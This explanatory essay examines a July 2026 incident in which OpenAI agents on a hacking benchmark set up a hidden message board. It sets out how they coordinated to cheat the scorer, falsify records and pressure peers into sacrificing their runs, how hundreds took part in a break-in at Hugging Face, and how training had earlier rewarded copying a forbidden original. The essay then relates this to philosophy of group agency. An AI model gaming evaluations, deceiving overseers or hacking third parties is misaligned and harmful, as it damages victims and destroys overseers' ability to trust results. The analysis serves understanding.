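# Self-sacrifice in AI agent swarms and the question of whether a swarm has goals

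## The July 2026 swarm and the question it raises

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation found a way to message each other. They divided up work and looked for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. A group of agents that interact and divide work without a person or a fixed program directing them is usually called a swarm, and these sacrifices raise the question of whether a swarm can have goals of its own.

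One agent, with the handle EARLY[big] (the brackets mark a redaction), still had a very large budget, the amount of computation an agent may use before its run ends. Other agents wanted it to finish early, which would trigger an experiment on the scorer, the automatic system that decides whether an agent has passed. The group would get the findings after EARLY[big] had stopped running. In its written reasoning, EARLY[big] noted that this would help the team, then wondered whether it "forfeits our chance?" The others told it to go ahead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) quote its conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." They found the exchange late in their work and could not determine how the experiment went.

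Whose goal did that decision serve? If EARLY[big] had nothing left to gain, it lost nothing by ending the run. That would explain why it did not refuse, but not why it helped, because an agent whose only aim was its own pass could just as well have kept trying or sat idle.

### Models, agents and copies

Much of the dispute depends on what kind of thing EARLY[big] was. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. An agent is one run of such a model with tools attached. Software gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. In this case, that loop ran for up to several days. Between commands, the model writes out its reasoning, called the "chain of thought", and EARLY[big]'s remarks about sacrifice come from that text.

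Starting the same model a thousand times creates a thousand agents. They are copies in that they share weights, but they have no common memory, so an agent learns what another has found only by reading something the other left behind. When a run ends, its agent is gone, but the model is unchanged.

Developers shape the weights partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The LessWrong essay *Liquid intelligence* points out that the reward acts on the model, while the agent that did the work gets nothing from it. Another LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, asks how training that favours high-scoring behaviour could produce agents willing to sacrifice their own score.

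The July runs complicate this because they were evaluations. An evaluation uses the same sort of scorer as training but does not ordinarily change the model's weights, so a pass would have gone into a table of results.

### From 7 to 13 July

The test, ExploitGym, is a collection of 898 hacking problems. Each gives the agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions warned that retrieving it any other way would count as a failure. Some of the problems (30 to 40 per cent, according to the benchmark's creators) have no solution, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

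From 7 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these problems, each in its own sealed-off virtual computer. But all of them could reach one internal service for installing software, and on 8 July several stuck agents discovered that they could leave short messages there. Late that evening one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Others found it, and within three hours 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. In its technical report, OpenAI traces notes of this kind back to training runs in May. The company had also wiped an earlier board, as a side effect, when it rebuilt the service on 6 July.

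The agents on the board were far from a random sample. Of the 898 problems, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but according to OpenAI, these made up 93 per cent of the problems that came up on the board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. This means the sacrifices are evidence about agents that had mostly run out of honest ways to succeed.

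Nearly all of them were also copies of a single model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and says it was trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The proportion looks slightly lower for the board as a whole. A search for traces of the board found 1,196 transcripts, of which 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. This make-up makes the swarm awkward evidence, because an agent that helps the group is, in almost every case, also helping copies of itself.

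### What "poisoned" meant

According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, agents had found a universal cheat within four hours, a way to work out the correct flag for any problem without attacking the software. They held off on submitting the flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, to confirm that the flag came from the intended flaw.

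On that assumption, merely seeing the flag was dangerous. The agents reasoned that an agent that had come across the flag by another route would fail even if it later found or faked a proper solution, because the scorer would look for the first place the flag appeared. They called such a run "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

They were mistaken. Both Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirm that the company's scorer never examined the route. A poisoned agent could have passed with the flag that it thought had ruined its chances. EARLY[big] was poisoned in this sense, and it probably made the same mistake when it estimated its own prospects. It thought it was giving up almost nothing, but it may have been giving up a near-certain pass.

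The same error caused the larger events. Hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool a check that did not exist. That work led to the attack on Hugging Face, because many agents were looking for clues about the scorer in the company's systems. The attack escalated on 11 July. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. It concludes that nothing the agents did in these events improved their scores.

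### Who investigated

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a plainer summary of it. Two non-profits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published a joint account the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and the contents of the main board.

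That was far more text than three people could read, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that these agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. This is a real weakness in the evidence about sacrifice, because a sympathetic reader could make a motive look nobler, or a plan more coherent, than it was. The few verbatim quotations are more reliable than the summaries, though Sol also selected most of them.

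The investigators' remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the evidence on that point comes from OpenAI alone. The accounts also differ on what the agents mainly wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for ready-made solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think that information about the scorer mattered more. They had an analysis agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most seem to have expressed both, though the investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

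### Four things "the goal" can mean

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, calls the agents a "civilization" in his narrative of the incident. When readers objected that it was a category mistake to describe software in terms of goals and sacrifices, he replied that the behaviour is impossible to make sense of without the language of intention. The question doesn't require so strong a claim. A sacrifice can be defined as an act that lowers an agent's own chance of success and raises that of others, whatever the agent feels, if anything. A goal can be defined as an outcome that a system's choices work towards even when circumstances change. These definitions don't settle which system has the goal, and in July at least four different things could count as that system.

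The assigned task was to break a given program using a given flaw, but training had rewarded more than doing tasks as assigned. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found an agent that had been told to rebuild a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a positive reward, which made this behavior more likely in the future. OpenAI also found that agents in training had occasionally used improvised channels to collaborate, and that training had reinforced this.

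The chain of thought is the main evidence for what an agent actually pursued in July. Many agents sought a passing score by any route. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task altogether and tried to gain access and credentials that might be useful to the collective. These goals need not be fixed traits of a model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* classes strong reward-seeking as a context-dependent goal, as opposed to one that a system pursues across many different settings.

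The group also produced a stock of shared tools and a serious intrusion at another company. Effects this large can occur without anyone intending them, as traffic jams do. A collective result is evidence of a group goal only if the group would have found another way to reach it if the first had been blocked.

EARLY[big]'s decision served a project that belonged to the board. It didn't help with EARLY[big]'s assigned task or, as far as EARLY[big] could tell, improve its score. The disagreement starts with whether the project was in any sense also EARLY[big]'s own.

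One view is that the swarm was the real agent and EARLY[big] was part of it, like a bee in a hive. The AI safety researcher David Krueger says in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* that bees in a hive "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". A second view is that the goals belonged to the individual agents. Each was trying to pass, and helped the others when it expected something in return or believed it had nothing to lose. A third view, close to what *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes, is that the goal belongs to the model they are all copies of, because training that rewards a whole team's success can teach a model to give up one copy's reward for the sake of the others. A fourth is that there was no such goal, and EARLY[big] complied with a message telling it to sacrifice itself, as models trained to follow instructions and cooperate with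 other agents tend to do.

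## What the agents gave up, case by case

EARLY[big] was not the only agent to put its own run at risk for the board. Wijk and colleagues call such acts "self-risking experiments", in which an agent does something that may make it fail its own task and the other agents get the information.

At first the volunteers came forward by themselves, but later other agents went looking for them. PHASEONE[big], an agent with a large budget, had taken over the work of the board's founder. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, including some that asked agents to act as recruiters. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into running an experiment, sometimes with a good deal of pressure.

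### Scripts left behind for the scorer

An agent stops running once it has submitted its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does. Agent 49903 realised that an agent could get round this by leaving behind a small script before submitting. The script, which the investigators call a trip-wire, would post a message to the board when the scorer checked the answer. The agent that left it would learn nothing and would risk failing, because a faulty script could interrupt the grading.

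Agents that were running out of budget quickly took up the idea on 9 July. Some set off their own scripts by accident and apologised to the board for the false alarm. A few got a message through after submitting, but it usually showed only that something had read the flag.

Wijk and colleagues give the reasoning of two agents that left scripts. One noted, in their paraphrase, that it would not see the evidence after it exited but that leaving the script would be altruistic. The other expected its run to end if its attack on the target succeeded, so it described the information as "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Since the second agent was still considering success, it presumably still had a pass to lose. But the danger to the grading doesn't come up in either passage, so both agents may have thought they were giving nothing up by helping.

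Agent 49903 did see the danger. Its script was more ambitious than the others, and might also have let it pass without the reverse-engineered flag, the board's universal cheat. As the time to submit approached, it was more than 90 per cent confident in the evidence for that flag, so the script could help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5 per cent. It put the risk of sabotaging its own submission at over 10 per cent, then at perhaps over 20. It wrote "Keep simple" and deleted the script minutes before submitting.

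Those sums are about 49903's own pass. The published passage has gaps, but in what remains, 49903 puts no value on anything the other agents might have learned. A commenter on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* says that 49903 had never seen the reverse-engineered flag and so had a clean run to protect. Wijk and colleagues do not report this, and 49903's remarks suggest instead that it meant to submit that flag.

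After the first wave the technique fell out of use until PHASEONE[big] made it a priority and put a series of agents in charge of it. Their job was to find volunteers near the end of their budgets and learn how the scorer was started and, ideally, whether the volunteer had passed. The attempts on 10 July seem to have produced nothing. Early on the 11th a recruiter signed up URI23816B, and a dozen or more agents seem to have sent it suggestions and code. One agent warned it that a wave of resets was about to hit their virtual computers, and persuaded agents to bring their plans forward. The resets didn't come when predicted, but URI23816B submitted anyway, and its script sent back the beginning of the command that runs the scorer. Wijk and colleagues don't quote any of its reasoning or say whether it passed.

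That result let later agents aim their scripts more precisely, and EARLY[big] later ran one of these improved versions. It was an odd choice of recruit because it had a very large budget, and recruiters usually wanted agents that were nearly finished. One message that helped persuade it included the words "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW".

### Targets brought down on purpose

In another project, agents tried to get round the impossible tasks by building altered copies of their target programs in which the specified flaw really could be exploited. They hoped that if a target went down, the system would replace it with the altered copy. To test this, an agent had to bring down its own target. If no replacement appeared, it could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Wijk and colleagues think the plan may have had no basis, since the system might never have loaded targets from where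 the agents had put their copies.

In one case, the agent giving permission told the test subject to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", a video game term for a death the player cannot undo. The test subject believed it was poisoned. It reasoned, "For our own, no way fix," and then, "Team asks test." It decided to run the experiment, but the outcome is not on record.

A volunteer with a clean run would have had a stake in this test, because success would have left it with a target it could break. The agent that accepted permadeath judged that it had no such stake, because a new target would not have removed the flag from its transcript.

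KAM1196A took longer to decide. It first promised to bring down its target, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Then it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, told it to go ahead, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned and would lose no score, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A then did what it called an "emotional check". It reported a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but wrote that "continuity and fairness says go". It also noted that the information was valuable to many and that its own mistake with the flag had lowered the value of its run, and it concluded, "We'll honor."

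Wijk and colleagues caution that they pieced the recruiter's message together from two fragments after leaving OpenAI's offices, and that they never confirmed that KAM1196A went through with the experiment.

On the morning of 11 July, KAM1196A worked out a way to falsify the record of its own commands and reasoned that this might let it pass, though the investigators mark the paraphrase of that reasoning as uncertain. They don't date its exchange with the recruiter, so it could have agreed to the sacrifice either before it had this hope or in spite of it.

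### Tests that ended in a crash

Early on 9 July, an agent called 10147 reported that its virtual computer had crashed and come back, apparently with the target restored. Other agents wanted to know whether they could cause such a reset deliberately. Agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to make a backup, announce its exact method and then risk its small remaining budget on an attempt while the others watched the board.

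Agent 53927 agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the test. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents' messages went from worry to a flat warning that the loss was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. They learned from the loss and became much more careful about forcing resets.

This is the clearest case of an agent losing its run after another agent asked it to take a risk. It's much less clear that 53927 meant to give anything up. None of its reasoning is public, and it could have gained from a success. A reset might restore a damaged target, and it would wipe recent activity from the transcript. Poisoned agents badly wanted that activity wiped. 53927 may have just gambled the little budget it had.

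The same doubt applies to agents that crashed while trying to falsify the records of their commands. TGA14565NEW succeeded on 9 July, and its transcript ends about 22 seconds later, probably because the attempt broke something it needed to run. That evening, the volunteers in a related experiment all suddenly went quiet, and ARVO66040 warned the board to stop the experiment. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. They did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. A working technique would have helped the whole board, including the agents that tested it.

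### Agents that refused

Agent 49903 is the only one in the published cases that considered an experiment that would put it at risk and then backed out, although KAM1196A tried to stall. Other refusals concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes one agent that saw what was happening on the board and decided, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another called it infrastructure hacking and concluded, "We should not."

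Some agents refused one step and carried on with the rest. Agent 38148c, which had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as social engineering. Another agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

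An agent that refused to work with others on the board also gave something up, because it lost the help of hundreds of agents on a task that might have been impossible. But the benefit, if any, went to Hugging Face. A sacrifice here has to improve other agents' chances, so these refusals don't count. They do show that an agent could read the board's messages and still decline to join in.

| Agent | What it put at risk | What others could learn | Who asked | Reasoning on record | Outcome |
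|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed agents that left scripts | Their grading, if the script failed | When and how the scorer ran | 49903 had proposed the idea to the board | Helps peers, no use to itself | Not reported individually |
| 49903 | Its grading | Whether a way round the flag check worked | Nobody; its own idea | Risk to its pass outweighed the benefit | Deleted the script and submitted |
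| URI23816B | Its grading | How the scorer was started | A recruiter | None published | Sent back part of the command; own score unknown |
| EARLY[big] | A very large remaining budget | More about the scorer | Several other agents | Own prospects "maybe already near zero" | Agreed; result unknown |
| The "permadeath" agent | Its target | Whether an altered target would load | An authorising agent, for the team | Poisoned, with "no way fix" | Decided to go ahead; result unknown |
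| KAM1196A | Its target and remaining budget | Information said to "save hundreds" | A coordinator, then ARVO36861B | Reluctant, but fairness and the value to many decided it | Agreed; not confirmed |
| 53927 | A small remaining budget | Whether agents could force a reset | 62370 | None published | Stopped running straight after the test |

### Believed and actual cost

An agent that agrees to a sacrifice gives up *p* − *q*, where *p* is its chance of passing if it refuses and *q* is its chance if it agrees. The agent decides using its own estimates of *p* and *q*, which can be badly wrong.

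An agent that believed it was poisoned put *p* close to zero. By that estimate it had little to lose from almost anything it did, and recruiters used this, as the message to KAM1196A shows. Agents on the board also protected those that had more to lose. DUPB, which had a working target and had not seen its flag, asked whether it could use falsified records to stage a success. GSTX[big] said it could, but warned it not to try yet, because a failed attempt might expose it to the flag and its clean run was worth more.

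The real scorer ignored how an agent had found its flag, so *p* was in fact close to one for any agent willing to submit the reverse-engineered flag. But an agent convinced that this flag was useless might have withheld it until its budget ran out, and failed anyway. The poisoned agents could therefore have passed, though some of them might never have submitted the flag.

The actual value of *q* depended on the experiment. EARLY[big] could leave a script behind and still pass if it submitted the right flag and the script didn't disturb the grading. In that case, it gave up only unused budget. An agent that brought down a target may also have been able to pass, if the scorer could still check the flag without that target. A crash before submission, as with 53927, made passing impossible.

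The recruiter may have asked KAM1196A to give up the most of any agent. Read literally, the recruiter's message asked it to use a wrong dummy answer as its final submission and leave out the reverse-engineered flag. If that reading is right, the recruiter told KAM1196A that it had no score to lose while asking it to withhold the one answer that would have passed. There is no sign that the recruiter knew the flag would have passed, since everyone on the board had the same mistaken idea of how the scorer worked.

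The mistake also hid how useful some of these experiments could have been. If a poisoned agent had submitted the right flag and its script had reported a pass, the board would have had strong evidence that poisoning did not matter.

When we ask what an agent was trying to achieve, whether its act was a sacrifice depends on what it believed it would lose, because it could not act on facts it didn't have. Someone who gives away a winning lottery ticket, thinking it has lost, has not been generous with the prize. By this measure, EARLY[big] and the permadeath agent gave up very little. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* describes the poisoned volunteers as individuals "with nothing left to lose". What an agent actually lost matters when we ask what training would reinforce, because training responds to the score an agent gets, not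 the score it expected.

"Nothing left to lose" fits some of the cases better than others. EARLY[big] wrote that its prospects were "maybe" near zero, and KAM1196A said that its error had lowered the value of its run, not that the run was now worthless. KAM1196A comes closest to an agent that saw a real loss, disliked it and accepted it. By contrast, 49903 put numbers on the risk to its own pass and declined.

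Some agents helped without believing that they were doomed. According to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel in an interview that certain agents had solved their tasks legitimately and had no fear of being poisoned, but still found the board and helped. One of them helped confirm that the reverse-engineered flag was correct. This is good evidence of a willingness to help others but weaker evidence of sacrifice, because an agent that already has its answer loses little by sharing what it knows.

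### How far the record can be trusted

The published evidence for these acts comes from fewer agents than it first appears to. Wijk and colleagues support their general claim that test subjects cared about their peers with five quotations, all from cases they have already described: the two agents that left scripts, EARLY[big], the permadeath agent and KAM1196A. Their example of a recruiter applying pressure reuses the message to KAM1196A.

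The agents' wording is also uncertain. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, so they paraphrased others. The word "altruistic" occurs only in paraphrases. One paraphrase appears twice, first as "it would be altruistic" and then as "it's altruistic to do it". The word "sacrifice" is more certain, since it occurs in verbatim reasoning from both EARLY[big] and KAM1196A. OpenAI also redacted the sizes of the budgets, so an outsider can't tell how much computation EARLY[big] agreed to give up.

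The last moments of a run matter most for a study of sacrifice, but they are poorly documented. Some of the roughly 1,300 transcripts break off early, and the investigators did not look carefully at what agents submitted when their budgets were about to run out. They also had to estimate when each action happened. These estimates were usually accurate to within a minute but could be off by hours near the end of a transcript. The 22-second gap between TGA14565NEW's success and its disappearance may therefore be imprecise.

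The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the three investigators could check. One investigator half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones. One analyst did not say explicitly that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. A second analyst, reviewing the incident, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. An analyst that counts the board's approval in an agent's favour is poorly suited to judge whether the board pushed a volunteer too hard. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts lied, but could not rule it out. Greenblatt wrote, as Mother Jones reports, that he had no strong reason to expect sabotage from them, though he thinks this will probably change.

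It is not known how often agents sacrificed themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe "many" agents that traded away their own chances and "a number of cases" in which test subjects crashed or ended their runs, but they give no total. They had analysts search every transcript for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to their own task, but that search picked out the most striking passages and did not measure a rate. The closest figure to a count is 351 messages that look like output from scripts left for the scorer, and the investigators expect most of these to be false alarms. There is also no figure for how many agents the recruiters approached, so the few volunteers quoted could represent most of those asked or a small minority.

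## The view that the swarm is an agent with its own goals

Nobody knows how many agents sacrificed themselves, but the number hardly matters if the swarm itself was the agent. When a company closes a branch, we explain the closure by the company's goals, whatever the branch manager thought about it. On this view, EARLY[big] agreed to end its run because the swarm needed to know how the scorer worked. EARLY[big]'s reasoning about its own prospects was part of how the swarm decided, as a manager's memo is part of how a company decides.

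Some of the first commentary on the incident leans toward this view. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, describe a swarm that had its own identity and dialect, ranked its members by merit and cooperated without instructions, to the point that some agents sacrificed themselves. They add that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently equal to a developer's instructions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes a software engineer who found the agents' language "very hivemind/cult like".

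Most of this describes a society. A country can have a dialect, a pecking order and citizens who die for it without having a mind. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, called the agents a "mini-society". The engineer's remark is only about vocabulary. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki, left by what seems to be a separate group of OpenAI agents pooling answers to a timed web-research task. CBS News reports that those agents also called themselves a "swarm", but students can share answers in an exam without forming a single agent. David Krueger's remark that a hive may have a single mind is closer to the full claim, but he was talking about bees rather than AI agents.

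Philosophers writing about courts, companies and states developed the argument that a group can be an agent in its own right.

### Firms and strikes

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), sets three conditions for any agent. It must have representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given what it believes. In List's example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to get it. These conditions, which come from List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), don't require a brain or feelings, so a company could meet them.

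A group agent also has to be reasonably rational as a whole. Its beliefs must mostly agree with each other and respond to evidence, and somebody must be able to act on them in the group's name. If a company's directors resolved every month both to expand and to shrink, it would be hard to say what the company wanted.

List takes "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as a claim about the company itself, rather than shorthand for what its managers intend, because our best explanations treat groups as agents. Economists model firms as profit-seekers, and scholars of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without attributing goals to it, he argues, we have the same kind of reason to believe in the group agent as we have to believe in gravity. He calls this justification provisional, since a better theory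 might explain the behaviour without a group agent.

The argument covers only groups whose behavior we can't explain without treating the group as an agent. That excludes pedestrians on a street, workers on strike, and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Strikers may share intentions and gain from acting together, but List thinks the individuals remain the agents. By his standard, the scale of the cooperation in July is little evidence that the swarm is an agent, because the swarm would have to be more like a firm than a strike.

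List also extends the idea to machines, suggesting that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. The machines he had in mind were driverless cars and drones, each a single system. A swarm mixes the two kinds of hardware, because its members are electronic and the messages, assignments and rules that join them are social.

His paper contrasts AI systems with firms. The people who build an AI system influence its attitudes, but its attitudes aren't made up of theirs. A firm's attitudes depend entirely on its members, in that they can't change unless something about the members changes. Philosophers call this supervenience. The July swarm depends on its agents in the same way, so anyone who says it has goals of its own has to explain what those goals add to the agents' goals.

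List has a practical reason to care whether a group is an agent. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Treating the company as an agent would fill that gap in responsibility, but List warns that the gap alone is not enough to show that the company is an agent. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face case, where treating the swarm as an agent is just as tempting because about 700 agents each did part of the damage.

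### Three judges and a verdict

Pettit and List argue that a group can have a mind of its own partly because it can hold a judgment that most of its members reject. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, they must find a defendant liable if, and only if, the defendant's negligence caused the harm and the defendant had a duty of care. They vote as follows.

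| | Negligence caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can go by the last column and let the defendant off. Or it can vote on each premise and derive the verdict from the results, in which case the defendant has to pay although two of the three judges think the defendant should not have to. Pettit calls the general problem the "discursive dilemma".

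It arises because different majorities support different premises, so few members may support all of them. If a share *s* of the members accepts each of *k* premises, the share that accepts all of them can be as low as 1 − *k*(1 − *s*), or zero if that number is negative. With two premises and two-thirds support for each, the overlap can be as small as one-third, as it is when only judge C accepts both. With three premises and the same support for each, it can be zero.

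Pettit also gives an example of this that involves a sacrifice. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts the protection, another doubts the danger and the third can't afford the loss. Each of these premises passes by two votes to one. If the group follows its votes on the premises, it gives up the money, even though every member thinks it shouldn't.

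A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. Pettit cites a theorem he and List proved about groups facing logically connected questions. It shows that no procedure can accept whatever consistent opinions the members hold, give each member equal weight, settle each question in the same way by the members' opinions on that question alone, and also always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. The court could keep its three answers consistent by requiring majorities of more than two-thirds, but it would then often have no answer.

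In practice, groups that care about consistency let their answers to some questions override the vote on others. They can accept the majority's premises and overrule its conclusion, or accept its conclusion and reject a premise. Pettit points out that this also happens over time, because a group that has voted on many issues eventually faces one that its earlier decisions have already settled. It must then either follow those decisions or contradict itself.

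This is why Pettit and List say that such a group's attitudes are its own. We can't explain why the court makes the defendant pay without mentioning its judgment that the defendant is liable, which only judge C shares. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments depend on its members' judgments taken as a set, not proposition by proposition. Someone could therefore know what every worker thinks about the pay sacrifice and still get the company's decision wrong. Neither philosopher thinks that a collective consciousness exists over and above the members, and Pettit explicitly denies it.

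### Whether the group's attitudes add anything

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the core of List and Pettit's argument is invalid. They start from the fact that groups must often believe what few of their members believe, and infer that facts about the group don't readily reduce to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from them. Someone might resist that inference because, in the court example, anyone who knows the rule and the judges' six votes on the premises can work out the verdict in a few seconds.

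The dilemma also assumes that members vote sincerely. Suppose judge A cares above all that the defendant goes free. A can vote against the first premise despite believing it. The premise then fails by two votes to one, and the court reaches the verdict A wanted. A's strategy explains this outcome better than the court's reasoning does. An agent could do something similar on a message board, where the group has only the information its members post. In July, one agent considered keeping a method to itself for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch", though Wijk and colleagues are not sure what it was worried about.

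List and Pettit's partial answer is that two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts if they follow different rules, and the rule is not any judge's opinion about the case. A critic can reply that the rule exists only because the judges are disposed to follow it, which is also a fact about individuals. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts the theory of group agency with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, which offers a way to start from individuals who align their intentions.

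The critics seem right that a group's attitudes can be predicted from its members' attitudes and its rules, but that doesn't make the group's attitudes unreal. A gas has a temperature even though we can calculate it from the motion of its molecules. The objection is stronger against using July as evidence. If the agents' attitudes and the board's rules account for everything that happened, we can describe EARLY[big]'s decision at either level, and no fact about the incident can show that the swarm's goal was the one that mattered.

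### What the board knew and wanted

The capacity to act is the easiest of List's three conditions to apply. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They add that the agents never found a general way past the scorer and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

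The swarm also had something that worked like beliefs. Agents stored their findings in thousands of shared messages and files, which later agents used. They revised some of these findings in response to new evidence. When the agents' virtual computers began to reset without warning, an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The theory lost support after many agents reported resets without heavy memory use. An agent called OUR057A claimed that the resets came at regular intervals, but others soon showed that they did not. Another agent, NEWSIG, later built a system that automatically reported the timing of resets to the board and could distinguish between some of the remaining explanations. Many agents contributed to this inquiry, so a history of any one agent's beliefs would leave most of it out.

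The board's most important belief never got this treatment. The founder passed its mistaken idea of the scorer on to PHASEONE[big], which organised its work around that idea. Firms make expensive mistakes too, so the error doesn't rule out a group agent. But it is a poor example of a mind separate from its members, since the members believed the same thing.

The case for the swarm having its own motivation is similar. By 10 July, most messages on the board concerned three broad ways of getting past the scorer. When one route stalled, agents tried another, and the work continued after the agents that started it were gone. A system with a goal would behave this way, but so would a group of agents that each had reason to want the same thing, as almost all the agents on the board did. People trapped in a building will also try one door after another, and those at the back will take over from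 those who tire, because each of them wants to get out.

The evidence on whether swarms act rationally is mixed. In one case, a team depended on a shared file that only one agent, B, was supposed to write. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, asking "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked up how a teammate had handled a similar emergency, decided "We should mirror" that response, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as permission. In a third case, an agent asked on the board for its work to be left alone, but somebody overwrote it anyway.

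D's decision is the closest thing in the published record to what Pettit describes, because D let an earlier decision of the team settle a new case. But it doesn't show a judgment that belonged to the group alone, because D did the reasoning itself and agreed with the result, and there is no sign that the other members would have decided differently. To show that, we would need a case in which the precedent conflicted with what most of the team wanted.

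We don't need a group mind to explain the vetoed email, because one agent's scruple fully explains it. The agent that wanted to write to a dataset's owner asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Agent 38148c objected, and the first agent obeyed: "Clear VETO, do not email." If most of the others would have sent the email, the group went against its majority. But a veto rule still settles each proposal by what members think of that same proposal, and List and Pettit's argument depends on rules that don't work that way.

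So the swarm could act and had a working store of beliefs. It also had a persistent aim, though this may only have been an aim its members shared. It was partly rational. The claim that it had a mind of its own depends mainly on whether it ever held a judgment that its members rejected, which is unknown.

### Predicting the swarm from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that applies however a group forms its judgments. In what he called the "intentional stance", we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, work out what it would rationally do, and check whether it does that. If this makes the system "usefully and voluminously predictable", then it has goals in the only sense that Dennett thinks we need. A person passes, but a volcano fails because we can predict it better with physics. List, who quotes the test, is stricter. He treats passing it as good evidence that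 a system meets his three conditions for agency, but not as what makes the system an agent.

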